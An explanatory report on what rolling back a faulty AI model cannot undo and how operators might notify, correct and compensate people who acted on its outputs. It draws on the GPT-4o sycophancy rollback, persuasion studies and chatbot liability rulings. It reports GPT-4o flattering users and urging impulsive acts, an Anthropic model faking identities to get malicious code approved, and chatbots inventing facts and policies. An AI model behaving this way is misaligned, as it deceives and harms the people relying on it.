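# What Rolling Back an AI Model Cannot Undo, and How to Repair the Harm Already Done

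## What a rollback restores and what it leaves in place

When an update to an AI system turns out to be faulty, its operator can usually restore the previous version within hours or days. Engineers call this a rollback. It stops the faulty version from making more errors, but by then people have acted on the earlier ones. Finding those people, telling them and compensating them for their losses is separate work, and the finance and medical software industries have more practice at it than AI companies do.

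In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and risky conduct. The company watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours, so some users may have had the faulty model for close to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts on the episode.

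Most of OpenAI's promises concerned future launches. The company had released the model because the measurements looked good, even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. It said that in future it would let behavioural problems block a release, test specifically for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, add an optional trial phase and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality and thanked those who had spoken up. Neither post mentions contacting the people who had talked to the faulty model or offering them anything.

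In a blog note on the second post, the software developer Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage postmortem. The comparison is fair, and it suggests why the post covers only the cause and prevention. A postmortem explains why a service failed and how to prevent a repeat, which addresses most of the problem if customers only had to wait. Someone whom ChatGPT encouraged that weekend to act on an angry impulse may need something else.

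### How a rollback works

For repair, a version means the full configuration that produced an answer. It includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model in every conversation), the settings, the tools the model can use and the surrounding software. A fault can lie in any of these or arise from how they interact. Microsoft warned in a 2026 post on its security blog that bad behaviour can emerge from the interaction of training data, fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents, and that an investigation may never isolate a single defect. Restoring the old weights may therefore not fix the problem if the system prompt is faulty.

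To roll back a model, the operator loads an earlier configuration from storage onto servers, checks that it runs, and redirects incoming requests to it, often in growing shares to avoid overloading anything. OpenAI gave stability as its reason for spreading its rollback over a day. Once all the traffic has moved, new questions get the old behaviour, and the operator can remove the faulty version.

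Changing a system prompt is much quicker than a rollback, and Willison described OpenAI's Sunday-night change as a temporary fix. But a new prompt also creates a new version. Over one long weekend, ChatGPT ran at least three versions of GPT-4o: the update, the update with amended instructions, and the restored predecessor. The exposure window, the period when a faulty version served some or all users, had no sharp start or end, and two people who asked the same question on the same Monday could have reached different versions.

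### What stays as it was

An answer depends on the model's version and the input. A rollback changes which version handles future inputs, but every earlier answer remains wherever it was sent.

Some of those answers are still in the system. A chat model normally receives the earlier turns of a conversation with each new message, and many products also store notes about a user between conversations. If that material contains faulty answers, the restored version receives them as context. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an industry group for security teams, includes extra containment steps for systems with memory: resetting the memory, isolating sessions, and purging conversation histories. It also calls for making forensic copies first. Those copies matter for repair too, since a purged history may have been the only record of who received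 a wrong answer.

The effects that remain outside the system are harder to correct. The largest group is probably advice that people have acted on and beliefs they have formed. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April whether to resign, got enthusiastic encouragement and sent the letter on Sunday. The restored model might advise caution on Tuesday, but the user would already have resigned.

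Beliefs can outlast even a full reversal. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the A-level school-leaving exams, the UK exam boards issued grades that an algorithm had produced by adjusting teachers' assessments. Following protests, they withdrew those grades worldwide and issued new ones based on the teachers' assessments alone. This went further than a rollback because it also replaced past decisions. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, where many pupils sit the same exams. Students had blamed their teachers for the algorithm's grades. Many apologised after the revision, but according to Wong and Rieder's account of the study in *After Harm* (2025), the teachers still resented the boards for having used them as shields, and students kept a sense of injustice although their grades had improved. Forty-seven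 interviews in one country don't show how common such feelings are, but they do establish that these feelings can persist after the grades have been corrected.

A rollback also leaves past promises and actions in place. If a shop's chatbot has promised a refund, the customer still has that promise after a different version replaces it. Systems that act on their own leave more behind. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) covered a case in which an Anthropic model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Replacing the model would not delete the accounts or recall the messages, so someone would have to find and undo each of them.

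Disclosed data is the third kind. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of how organisations have responded to real incidents, includes one in which Microsoft's AI research team accidentally exposed internal data. Microsoft revoked the access token, the credential that opened the data, and investigated the potential impact. Revoking a token blocks new access but doesn't remove copies people have already made. People caused this leak, not a model's answer, but rolling back a model has the same limit. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) consider a much worse case in *Deployment Corrections*, a framework for developers of the most advanced models. They argue that once a user has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen and circulated it widely, containment of that incident has failed, and restricting the model can only prevent further incidents.

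### Copies in other people's hands

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot roll back the downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do after release: monitor usage, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can modify it, build it into a product and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

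Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a few hours are enough for copies to spread beyond its control. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and soon deleted it because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded it and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Such sites can remove the copies they host, but there is no way to roll back every existing copy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone adopt it, and products built on the old weights still have the flaw.

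Some partial measures remain for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access in stages before full release. It also describes ways to recognise a model's descendants after release, by inferring which base model a variant comes from or by watermarking the weights so that copies stay identifiable after modification. These techniques might reveal that a product contains the faulty weights, but not who used the product. The deployer (the organisation that runs the model in its own service, as distinct from the provider that developed it) can still roll that service back, and is the most likely to have logs of the conversations.

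### Exposed, affected and harmed people

Suppose a bank's assistant wrongly tells customers that they can repay a loan early for free, when the fee is £500. The faulty version runs for three days and serves 10,000 customers, who are all exposed users, whether or not the assistant gave them a wrong answer. Of the 400 who ask about early repayment, the 250 who get the wrong answer are the affected users. Forty of them then repay early, which they would not have done had they known about the fee. In ten of these cases, a co-borrower who never used the assistant pays half the fee. The harmed people total fifty, ten of whom do not appear in the chat logs, and the fees come to £20,000.

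The bank now has several tasks. Stopping means ending the supply of wrong answers, by rollback or another measure. O'Brien (2024), in a summary of *Deployment corrections*, also lists blocking certain users, limiting how often they can send requests, filtering outputs, prohibiting some uses and shutting the model down. Correcting means replacing the wrong information with the right information, both in the bank's records and in its customers' minds. Prompt correction most helps the 210 affected users who have not yet repaid, because it spares them the entire loss. Notifying means telling people that the error occurred and may concern them. A letter that only states the £500 fee corrects the information without disclosing the error, so a customer who has already paid might read it and never realise that the bank was at fault.

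Restitution restores someone to the position they were in before the wrong. Here the bank would refund the fee and reopen the loan on its old terms for anyone who wants it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, mentions a real example, a legal settlement in Idaho guaranteeing that people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut would continue to receive their original budgets. Compensation is money or another benefit for a loss that nobody can reverse. If one of the forty emptied her savings to repay the loan and then lost a flat because she had no deposit left, the bank can only pay her, because it cannot get the flat back from its new owner.

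Redress is whatever an individual receives for a past wrong, in either form. Remediation is the whole effort of finding the people affected, telling them, correcting records and compensating them. But security engineers commonly use "remediation" to mean repairing the model, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams do. A company can therefore truthfully report that remediation is complete in the engineers' sense before it has contacted any customers.

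### What incident-response guidance asks for

Published guidance on AI incidents gives detailed steps for repairing the system but few for helping the people affected. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that, after containing an incident, an organisation find the root cause, retrain or patch the model, clean its data, test it before redeployment, hold a review within one to two weeks and report to regulators where the law requires it. Its steps for affected users are to identify them and communicate with them. Microsoft sets out three stages: emergency filters in the first hour, wider mitigations over the next day, and then a fix at the source. None of these repairs anything for users. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) centres its framework on observing a system while it runs and isolating the components that misbehave.

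Japan AISI and the others write mainly about systems, often for security teams, so a company might handle redress through its lawyers or complaints department instead. However, the playbooks do not refer redress to anyone else. The field also does not regard the playbooks as finished. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July of that year, still lists developing them as work that organisations could take on, and includes a return to "known-safe model checkpoints" among the steps for providers.

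NIST's *Manage* guidance, part of the US standards agency's playbook for AI risk, goes further by recommending that organisations share information about errors and negative impacts with the people concerned. It also recommends keeping a database of reported errors and a version history, without which nobody could work out when people were exposed to a faulty version. Its suggested actions on incidents do not include compensation.

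O'Brien, Ee and Williams come closest to addressing redress. They propose notifying customers in tiers, starting with safety-critical ones such as developers of mental-health apps, and reaching individual subscribers by email and a public announcement. They also suggest that providers consider refunds or other remedies, but their examples are credits for downtime and payments for business losses caused by the correction. These remedies compensate customers for losing the model, not for harm from its outputs while it was running. For downstream applications and their users, they call best practice on remedies "unclear".

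*The Fall of an Algorithm* examined cases in which owners abandoned an algorithm after deploying it. In most of them, the owners did not reconsider the decisions it had already produced, and financial reparations were rare. The researchers knew of no employers that had re-screened résumés rejected by an algorithm, and no officials who had reopened child-welfare investigations closed with an algorithm's help. Wong and Rieder attribute this neglect to a focus on preventing harm, with ethics guidelines that list redress as a requirement but say almost nothing about what it involves. They also doubt that reversing decisions and paying money would be enough after a serious wrong. In the A-level case, they would have added a clear acceptance of responsibility and public apologies to the students and teachers.

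## Advice already acted on and beliefs already formed

A wrong answer usually does harm in stages. The user believes it, decides something because of it, acts on that decision and then faces the consequences. One bank customer who is wrongly told that repaying a loan early is free may believe it for months and do nothing, while another may repay within the hour. How much a correction can help depends on which stage the user has reached when it arrives.

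At the first two stages, a correction can prevent the whole loss if the person reads and believes it. After the person has acted, it helps only if they can undo what they did. Once the consequences have occurred, it can't prevent them, but it may still lead someone to see a doctor or let them know that they have a claim. It can also shift misplaced blame, as when students in Bangladesh blamed their teachers for the algorithm's grades.

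Many people act on a model's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK residents and had most of them discuss a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The high control figure suggests that some of the advice was easy to follow or matched what people would have done anyway. But participants also reported following more than 60% of the advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the suggested action was.

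The researchers had filtered out harmful replies and told everyone to treat the advice with caution, so the trial measured how readily people act on ordinary advice. People might be warier of bad advice, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users of automated systems overlook signs of error or assume the system knows better than they do. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting took extra effort.

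Sometimes someone other than the user acts on a chatbot's advice. In the experiment behind *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Their physicians then prescribed less in categories where overuse is common and ordered more diagnostic tests, because the patients arrived with different information and requests. Those changes may well have been improvements. But if a faulty chatbot had prompted them, a correction sent only to the patients would not have reached the physicians.

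### Not yet acted on, reversible and irreversible

The table traces three hypothetical wrong answers from a chatbot. The chatbot tells a patient that it is safe to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, a saver that a share price is about to collapse, and a third user that a friend's silence proves the friend has betrayed them.

| | Health | Money | Personal relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet acted on | The patient is still taking the tablets | The saver plans to sell on Friday | An angry message is still in the drafts folder |
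| Acted on, reversible | The patient stopped last week, is unharmed and can restart with a doctor's help | The saver has sold, but the price has barely moved | The friend has read the message and would accept an apology |
| Irreversible | The patient has had a stroke | The price has doubled, and the saver can no longer afford as many shares | The user has taken revenge by revealing the friend's secret |

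People in the middle row can stay there only for a limited time, because each day off the tablets adds risk, the share price moves, and the friend gets used to the break. A correction therefore has two deadlines, one for preventing the action and a later one for reversing it. Financial harm is the easiest of the three to repair because, unlike a stroke, the saver's loss can be made up with a payment even after the second deadline.

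Some errors cause harm gradually. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by the economist Taha Choukhmane, who found that AI advice would bring most people closer to what standard economic models recommend but does poorly at adjusting spending after an income shock. Suppose someone loses a job and, on a chatbot's advice, keeps spending as before. A correction three months later can protect their remaining savings but won't restore the money they have already spent.

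### How quickly the chance to prevent harm runs out

Suppose that half of the people who will act on a wrong answer have done so after three days, and that the rest continue at the same rate, so that half of the remainder act in every further three days. The share who have not yet acted after *t* days is

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

where *h* is the time in which half of them act, here three days. A notice on day 14 finds (1/2)^(14/3), or about 4%, who have not yet acted. On day 7 the figure is 20%, and on day 1 it is 79%.

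The same calculation applies to the forty bank customers who repaid their loans early and lost £500 each. If the bank had sent a notice one day after the wrong answer, it would have reached about 32 of them in time and saved about £16,000 of the £20,000. A notice after a week would have saved about £4,000, and one after two weeks less than £800. To reach 90% of the forty in time, the bank would have had to write within about eleven hours.

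People can start acting on an answer as soon as they receive it, which may be well before the operator notices a fault. Some ChatGPT users may have had the sycophantic GPT-4o for close to five days. At the assumed rate, more than two thirds of the people who were going to act on an answer from the first day would have done so before the rollback finished.

The three-day figure is invented, and the real one surely varies with the decision. Luettgau and colleagues asked only once whether people had followed the advice, so their trial can't be used to estimate how quickly people act on it. Assuming a steady rate is also a simplification. People answer an angry text within minutes but file a tax return near its due date. If everyone misled about a tax rule is waiting for a deadline next month, a notice on day 14 reaches them all in time. An operator with too few staff to contact everyone at once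 should therefore start with the answers that lead to the fastest and least reversible actions.

### Errors that outlast the system

Users can also keep making a faulty system's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023) first reported this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They asked volunteers to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue by judging whether each image had more dark or light cells. Some volunteers saw a recommendation from a simulated AI above each image. The recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

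Their second experiment had 199 participants. With the AI's recommendations on screen, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the misleading images, against 6% in a group that worked alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the assisted group still got 18% wrong, against 5%, so almost half of the extra error remained. In a third experiment with 197 people, those who started with the AI had an error rate of 37% with it and then 33% without it, which was not a significant drop. Participants also extended the mistake to evenly split images that the AI had never labelled. On those images, the groups differed by 0.37 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.61 in the third. Noticing that the AI made mistakes offered limited protection, since 81% of the participants in the third experiment had done so.

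Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test with 243 people and added a warning before the task that AI systems can be biased and make errors. After the AI was turned off, participants who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the misleading images, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The warned group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the warning's benefit is uncertain. The warning made little difference while the AI was on, when the two groups using it misclassified 35% and 32% of these images.

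This procedure closely resembles a silent rollback. The participants learned that the AI was off, but nobody told them which images it had got wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the leftover error a specific notice would have removed. The delay was also very short, because the whole task took about 15 minutes, and the error might not last for weeks.

Later studies are closer to real work. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with medical trainees. Those who had received advice from a biased AI repeated its bias when they later worked without it. They had also learned something from it, and were slightly more accurate on the kinds of case where it had been right. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot) found that in several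 kinds of task, people who repeatedly used a biased AI became more biased.

Experience seems to correct such errors poorly. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classification of each patient, chose whether to give a treatment and then saw the outcome. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. They had no patient history and only two options, so doctors on a ward have more chances to notice a conflict. Still, a hospital that replaces a faulty diagnostic tool would be unwise to assume that its staff will unlearn the tool's errors without help.

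### How long persuaded opinions last

The longest follow-ups come from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how much people's opinions changed after a language model argued for a position on a British political issue. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

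In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) went back to 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The models had originally moved their opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points (14%) of that shift remained. An effect that lost 60% in the first month and kept fading at that rate would be almost gone after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect falls steeply at first and leaves a small remainder that fades slowly.

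In a separate experiment, the 2026 team had a model ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Donations were 21 pence higher than after an unrelated chat. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect, but the charity still had the first donations. A faulty chatbot's influence on opinion may largely wear off, while a payment or resignation made on its advice still stands. This is a reason to send the first notices to people who may be about to act.

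Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants could hardly tell when a model was misinforming them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. A public announcement that asks users to work out for themselves whether they got a wrong answer would therefore miss many of those who did, so the notice has to identify the answer.

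### What flattery does to later behaviour

The fault in GPT-4o was flattery, and experiments on flattering models mostly measure what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked to a model about a real conflict from their past, and the model either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a flattering response, 50% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after a critical one. Nobody checked whether participants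 later made up with the other person.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned an AI talked with it every other day. Users of a sycophantic model reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of a neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but spent as much time with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 participants, people were no more inclined to blame the other party in a conflict after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one.

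These seemingly inconsistent results come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality. For a rollback, the right comparison is with what the previous version would have told the same user. That version was probably not harshly critical, since the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including a version of GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The update's effect on an average user was therefore probably closer to the small effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found. But averages are a poor guide to the effect on users in crisis, among whom most of the severe harm would be expected.

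### Why corrections work only in part

People who read and accept a correction may still reason from the old information, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the classic test, in which participants read 10 to 15 short statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable materials were to blame, and a later one retracts this. When participants are then asked about the fire, they still rely on the retracted information, even when they demonstrably remember the retraction. The effect also extends to memory and decisions, according to *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*.

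*You don't have to tell a story!* describes two current explanations. People may fail to update their mental picture of the event with the correction, or they may remember the original claim without the correction. On the first account, a retraction that offers no other cause for the fire leaves a gap, and the flammable materials are the only candidate to fill it.

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected vary widely. Chan and colleagues (2017) pooled 52 samples and found a large remaining influence, of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. In both meta-analyses, corrections helped a good deal but on average did not eliminate the influence. The large gap between the estimates suggests that the remaining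 influence depends heavily on the material and on how researchers measure it. For example, in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the impact of positive and negative falsehoods equally, but the negative ones had shifted attitudes more to begin with, so some of their effect remained. A chatbot's false alarm may therefore be harder to undo with a correction than its false reassurance.

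The most dependable way to improve a correction is to supply a replacement for the wrong information. In the fire story, people rely less on the flammable materials if the retraction also names another cause, such as arson. The experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* produced no evidence that explaining how a mistake came about makes a correction work better. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found little difference between formats, and turning the correction into a story brings no clear benefit either. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error, and worse after a delay or repeated exposure to the false claim.

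A message blaming a software update would therefore do little to help the bank's customer understand the loan. A better message would state that the fee is £500, point to the clause that sets it and say that the assistant's answer on a given date was wrong. It should come from the bank, preferably through the same assistant. A conversation may work even better. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a personalised dialogue with an AI initially reduced misconceptions about psychology more than a textbook refutation did. Two months later, both groups were still doing better than a control group.

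Flattery is harder to correct because there is often no right answer to replace it with. OpenAI cannot know whether a particular user should have resigned. It could tell the user that the model agreed too readily that weekend, and suggest asking the restored version or a friend the same question. This is a weaker correction than supplying a right answer, because it only retracts the encouragement.

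### Whether a few days' exposure is enough

Any lasting effect of a weekend with a faulty chatbot should be weaker than in these experiments. Vicente and Matute's volunteers knew nothing about the disease beforehand, met the same error ten times in quick succession and had nobody to ask. A ChatGPT user asks about many subjects, may meet a given error only once and can look the answer up elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also found a smaller effect in a more realistic setting. Flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by 62% and 43% in two experiments with imagined conflicts, but by 25% when the conflict was their own. Habit may also matter, since users in *Tailored to you* (2026) became slightly more likely to take a chatbot's advice over repeated sessions.

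This objection is persuasive for general attitudes and habits of judgement. A few days are probably too short for most users to absorb a faulty model's way of thinking, and the persuasion studies suggest that much of what they did absorb would fade within months. The objection is much weaker for specific advice. A customer can act on the claim that repayment is free after reading it once, and in the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the participants who reported following GPT-4o's advice had talked to it for 20 minutes.

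Small effects can also add up across a large service. If the sycophantic update led one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to take a serious step that the previous version would not have encouraged, 5,000 people would have done so. Experiments of this kind could help estimate that number, but they cannot identify the people affected. With a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction, a randomly chosen user of the flattering model would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. To find out who was harmed, an operator has to read the model's responses to each person and ask what that person did next.

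## Promises made and actions taken by the system

When a system makes promises or acts by itself, rather than giving advice and leaving the next step to a person, its operator can end up owing money or having to undo changes in other companies' records. The law doesn't always let the operator take back what the system promised or did.

### When a chatbot's promise binds its operator

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the rate after travel. Moffatt paid full price for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and, a few days later, for a flight back. Moffatt applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

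British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline was ready to correct the chatbot for later passengers but still refused Moffatt the refund.

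Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) presents the phrase "separate legal entity" as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

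Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, that they had reasonably relied on it, and that they had lost money as a result. The airline replied that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

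Rivers needed the bereavement fare to calculate the damages. An Air Canada agent had told Moffatt by phone that it was about $380 each way, and Rivers assumed this was right because the airline offered no other figure. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost 979.48 Canadian dollars. Rivers put the price paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88. (The two ticket prices in his decision add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost ten dollars to an arithmetic error.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

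Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reliance and a loss. Of the 250 bank customers whom the assistant wrongly told that early repayment was free, only the 40 who then repaid would have a similar claim. The other 210 might argue that the bank had made them a binding offer, but that claim is less certain.

Whoever repairs the harm also has to choose between keeping the promise and undoing its effects. Rivers said the aim was to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading statement, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full fare. Yet the award gave Moffatt the trip at the reduced fare, as the chatbot had promised. For the bank's customers, both approaches mean refunding the £500 fee, but keeping the promise leaves the loan repaid, while undoing its effects means reopening the loan.

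### Later rulings on what chatbots say

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a higher court has since rejected the same defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. A beauty practice's chatbot had allegedly told consumers that its two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. The court held the doctors responsible for what the chatbot said, whatever data it had learned from, and refused to treat it as a third party. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The court prohibited the false claims, but such an injunction, like a rollback, protects only future customers. Someone who had already chosen the practice because of the chatbot's answer would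 have to bring their own claim.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault. DLA Piper found no decided American case like Moffatt's.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result about a chatbot's promise to pay a user. In June 2025 the user asked the chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI lacks the capacity for civil rights and therefore cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, according to City News Service. It also classified the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so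 users must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm, Sixth Tone reported. The January 2026 judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

The Canadian and Chinese rulings conflict less than they seem to. Rivers held Air Canada liable because its chatbot gave careless information about the airline's own fares, and a customer reasonably relied on it. Like the Chinese court, he did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. In the Chinese case, few people would have relied on the chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake, and the developer in Hangzhou had no connection with the university. An operator checking its logs after a fault should therefore look first for statements about its own prices, refunds and conditions.

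Some of those statements will be false restrictions. In April 2025, the support bot of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The company had no such policy. A customer who buys a second subscription after an answer like that has a loss much like Moffatt's. A customer who stops using a second laptop also loses something, but may never complain, because the answer looks like an ordinary rule.

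### When an operator can cancel a mistaken deal

Operators sometimes want to withdraw an offer because it was too generous. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that did this. The law lets a party escape a deal made by mistake only in narrow circumstances. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected a cryptocurrency exchange's argument that it could cancel trades because of a mistake.

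Quoine ran the exchange and also placed about 98% of its market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for trading ether against bitcoin. By 19 April so few of the existing orders remained that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as customers who might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

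The best price available was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. It came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose software calculated its prices from other people's orders. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders to calculate from. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

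Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the entries in the accounts. B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge found that this notice was not part of the agreement, and the Court of Appeal agreed that no term gave Quoine the right to cancel. By reversing the trades, Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 and acquired a new liability.

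Quoine's remaining defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other knew of the mistake. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court may set the contract aside if that party also acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority considered what the person who wrote or ran the program knew, up to the moment of the contract. It asked whether Boonen had written the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. He had lowered the price twice, to 50 and then to 10 bitcoin, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority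 also held that the borrowers had made no mistake about the terms. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was no reason to deprive B2C2 of its contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He argued that under the majority's approach, Boonen would have needed either to foresee these trades or to believe that every trade at his price must be a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had given its own answer the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he would have allowed Quoine to cancel as long as this did not harm third parties who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. That limit could easily have mattered, because B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other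 exchanges before the reversal, though neither side relied on those sales.

For most chatbot errors, Mance's disagreement with the majority makes little difference. The customer is a person who reads the offer before accepting it, so a court can ask what that person knew. Moffatt had no reason to doubt a plausible refund rule, but someone who talks a dealer's chatbot into selling a new car for one dollar knows that the dealer did not intend it. The disagreement matters more when the customer sends an AI agent to shop. A language model's developers do not choose its individual answers, so asking what they had in mind when they built it will rarely settle a dispute. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that "could be said to have a mind of their own".

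### An international rule for unexpected actions

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, proposes a rule that does not depend on the programmer. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, according to the UN Information Service (2024), and the UN General Assembly followed with a resolution in December. The model law is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems.

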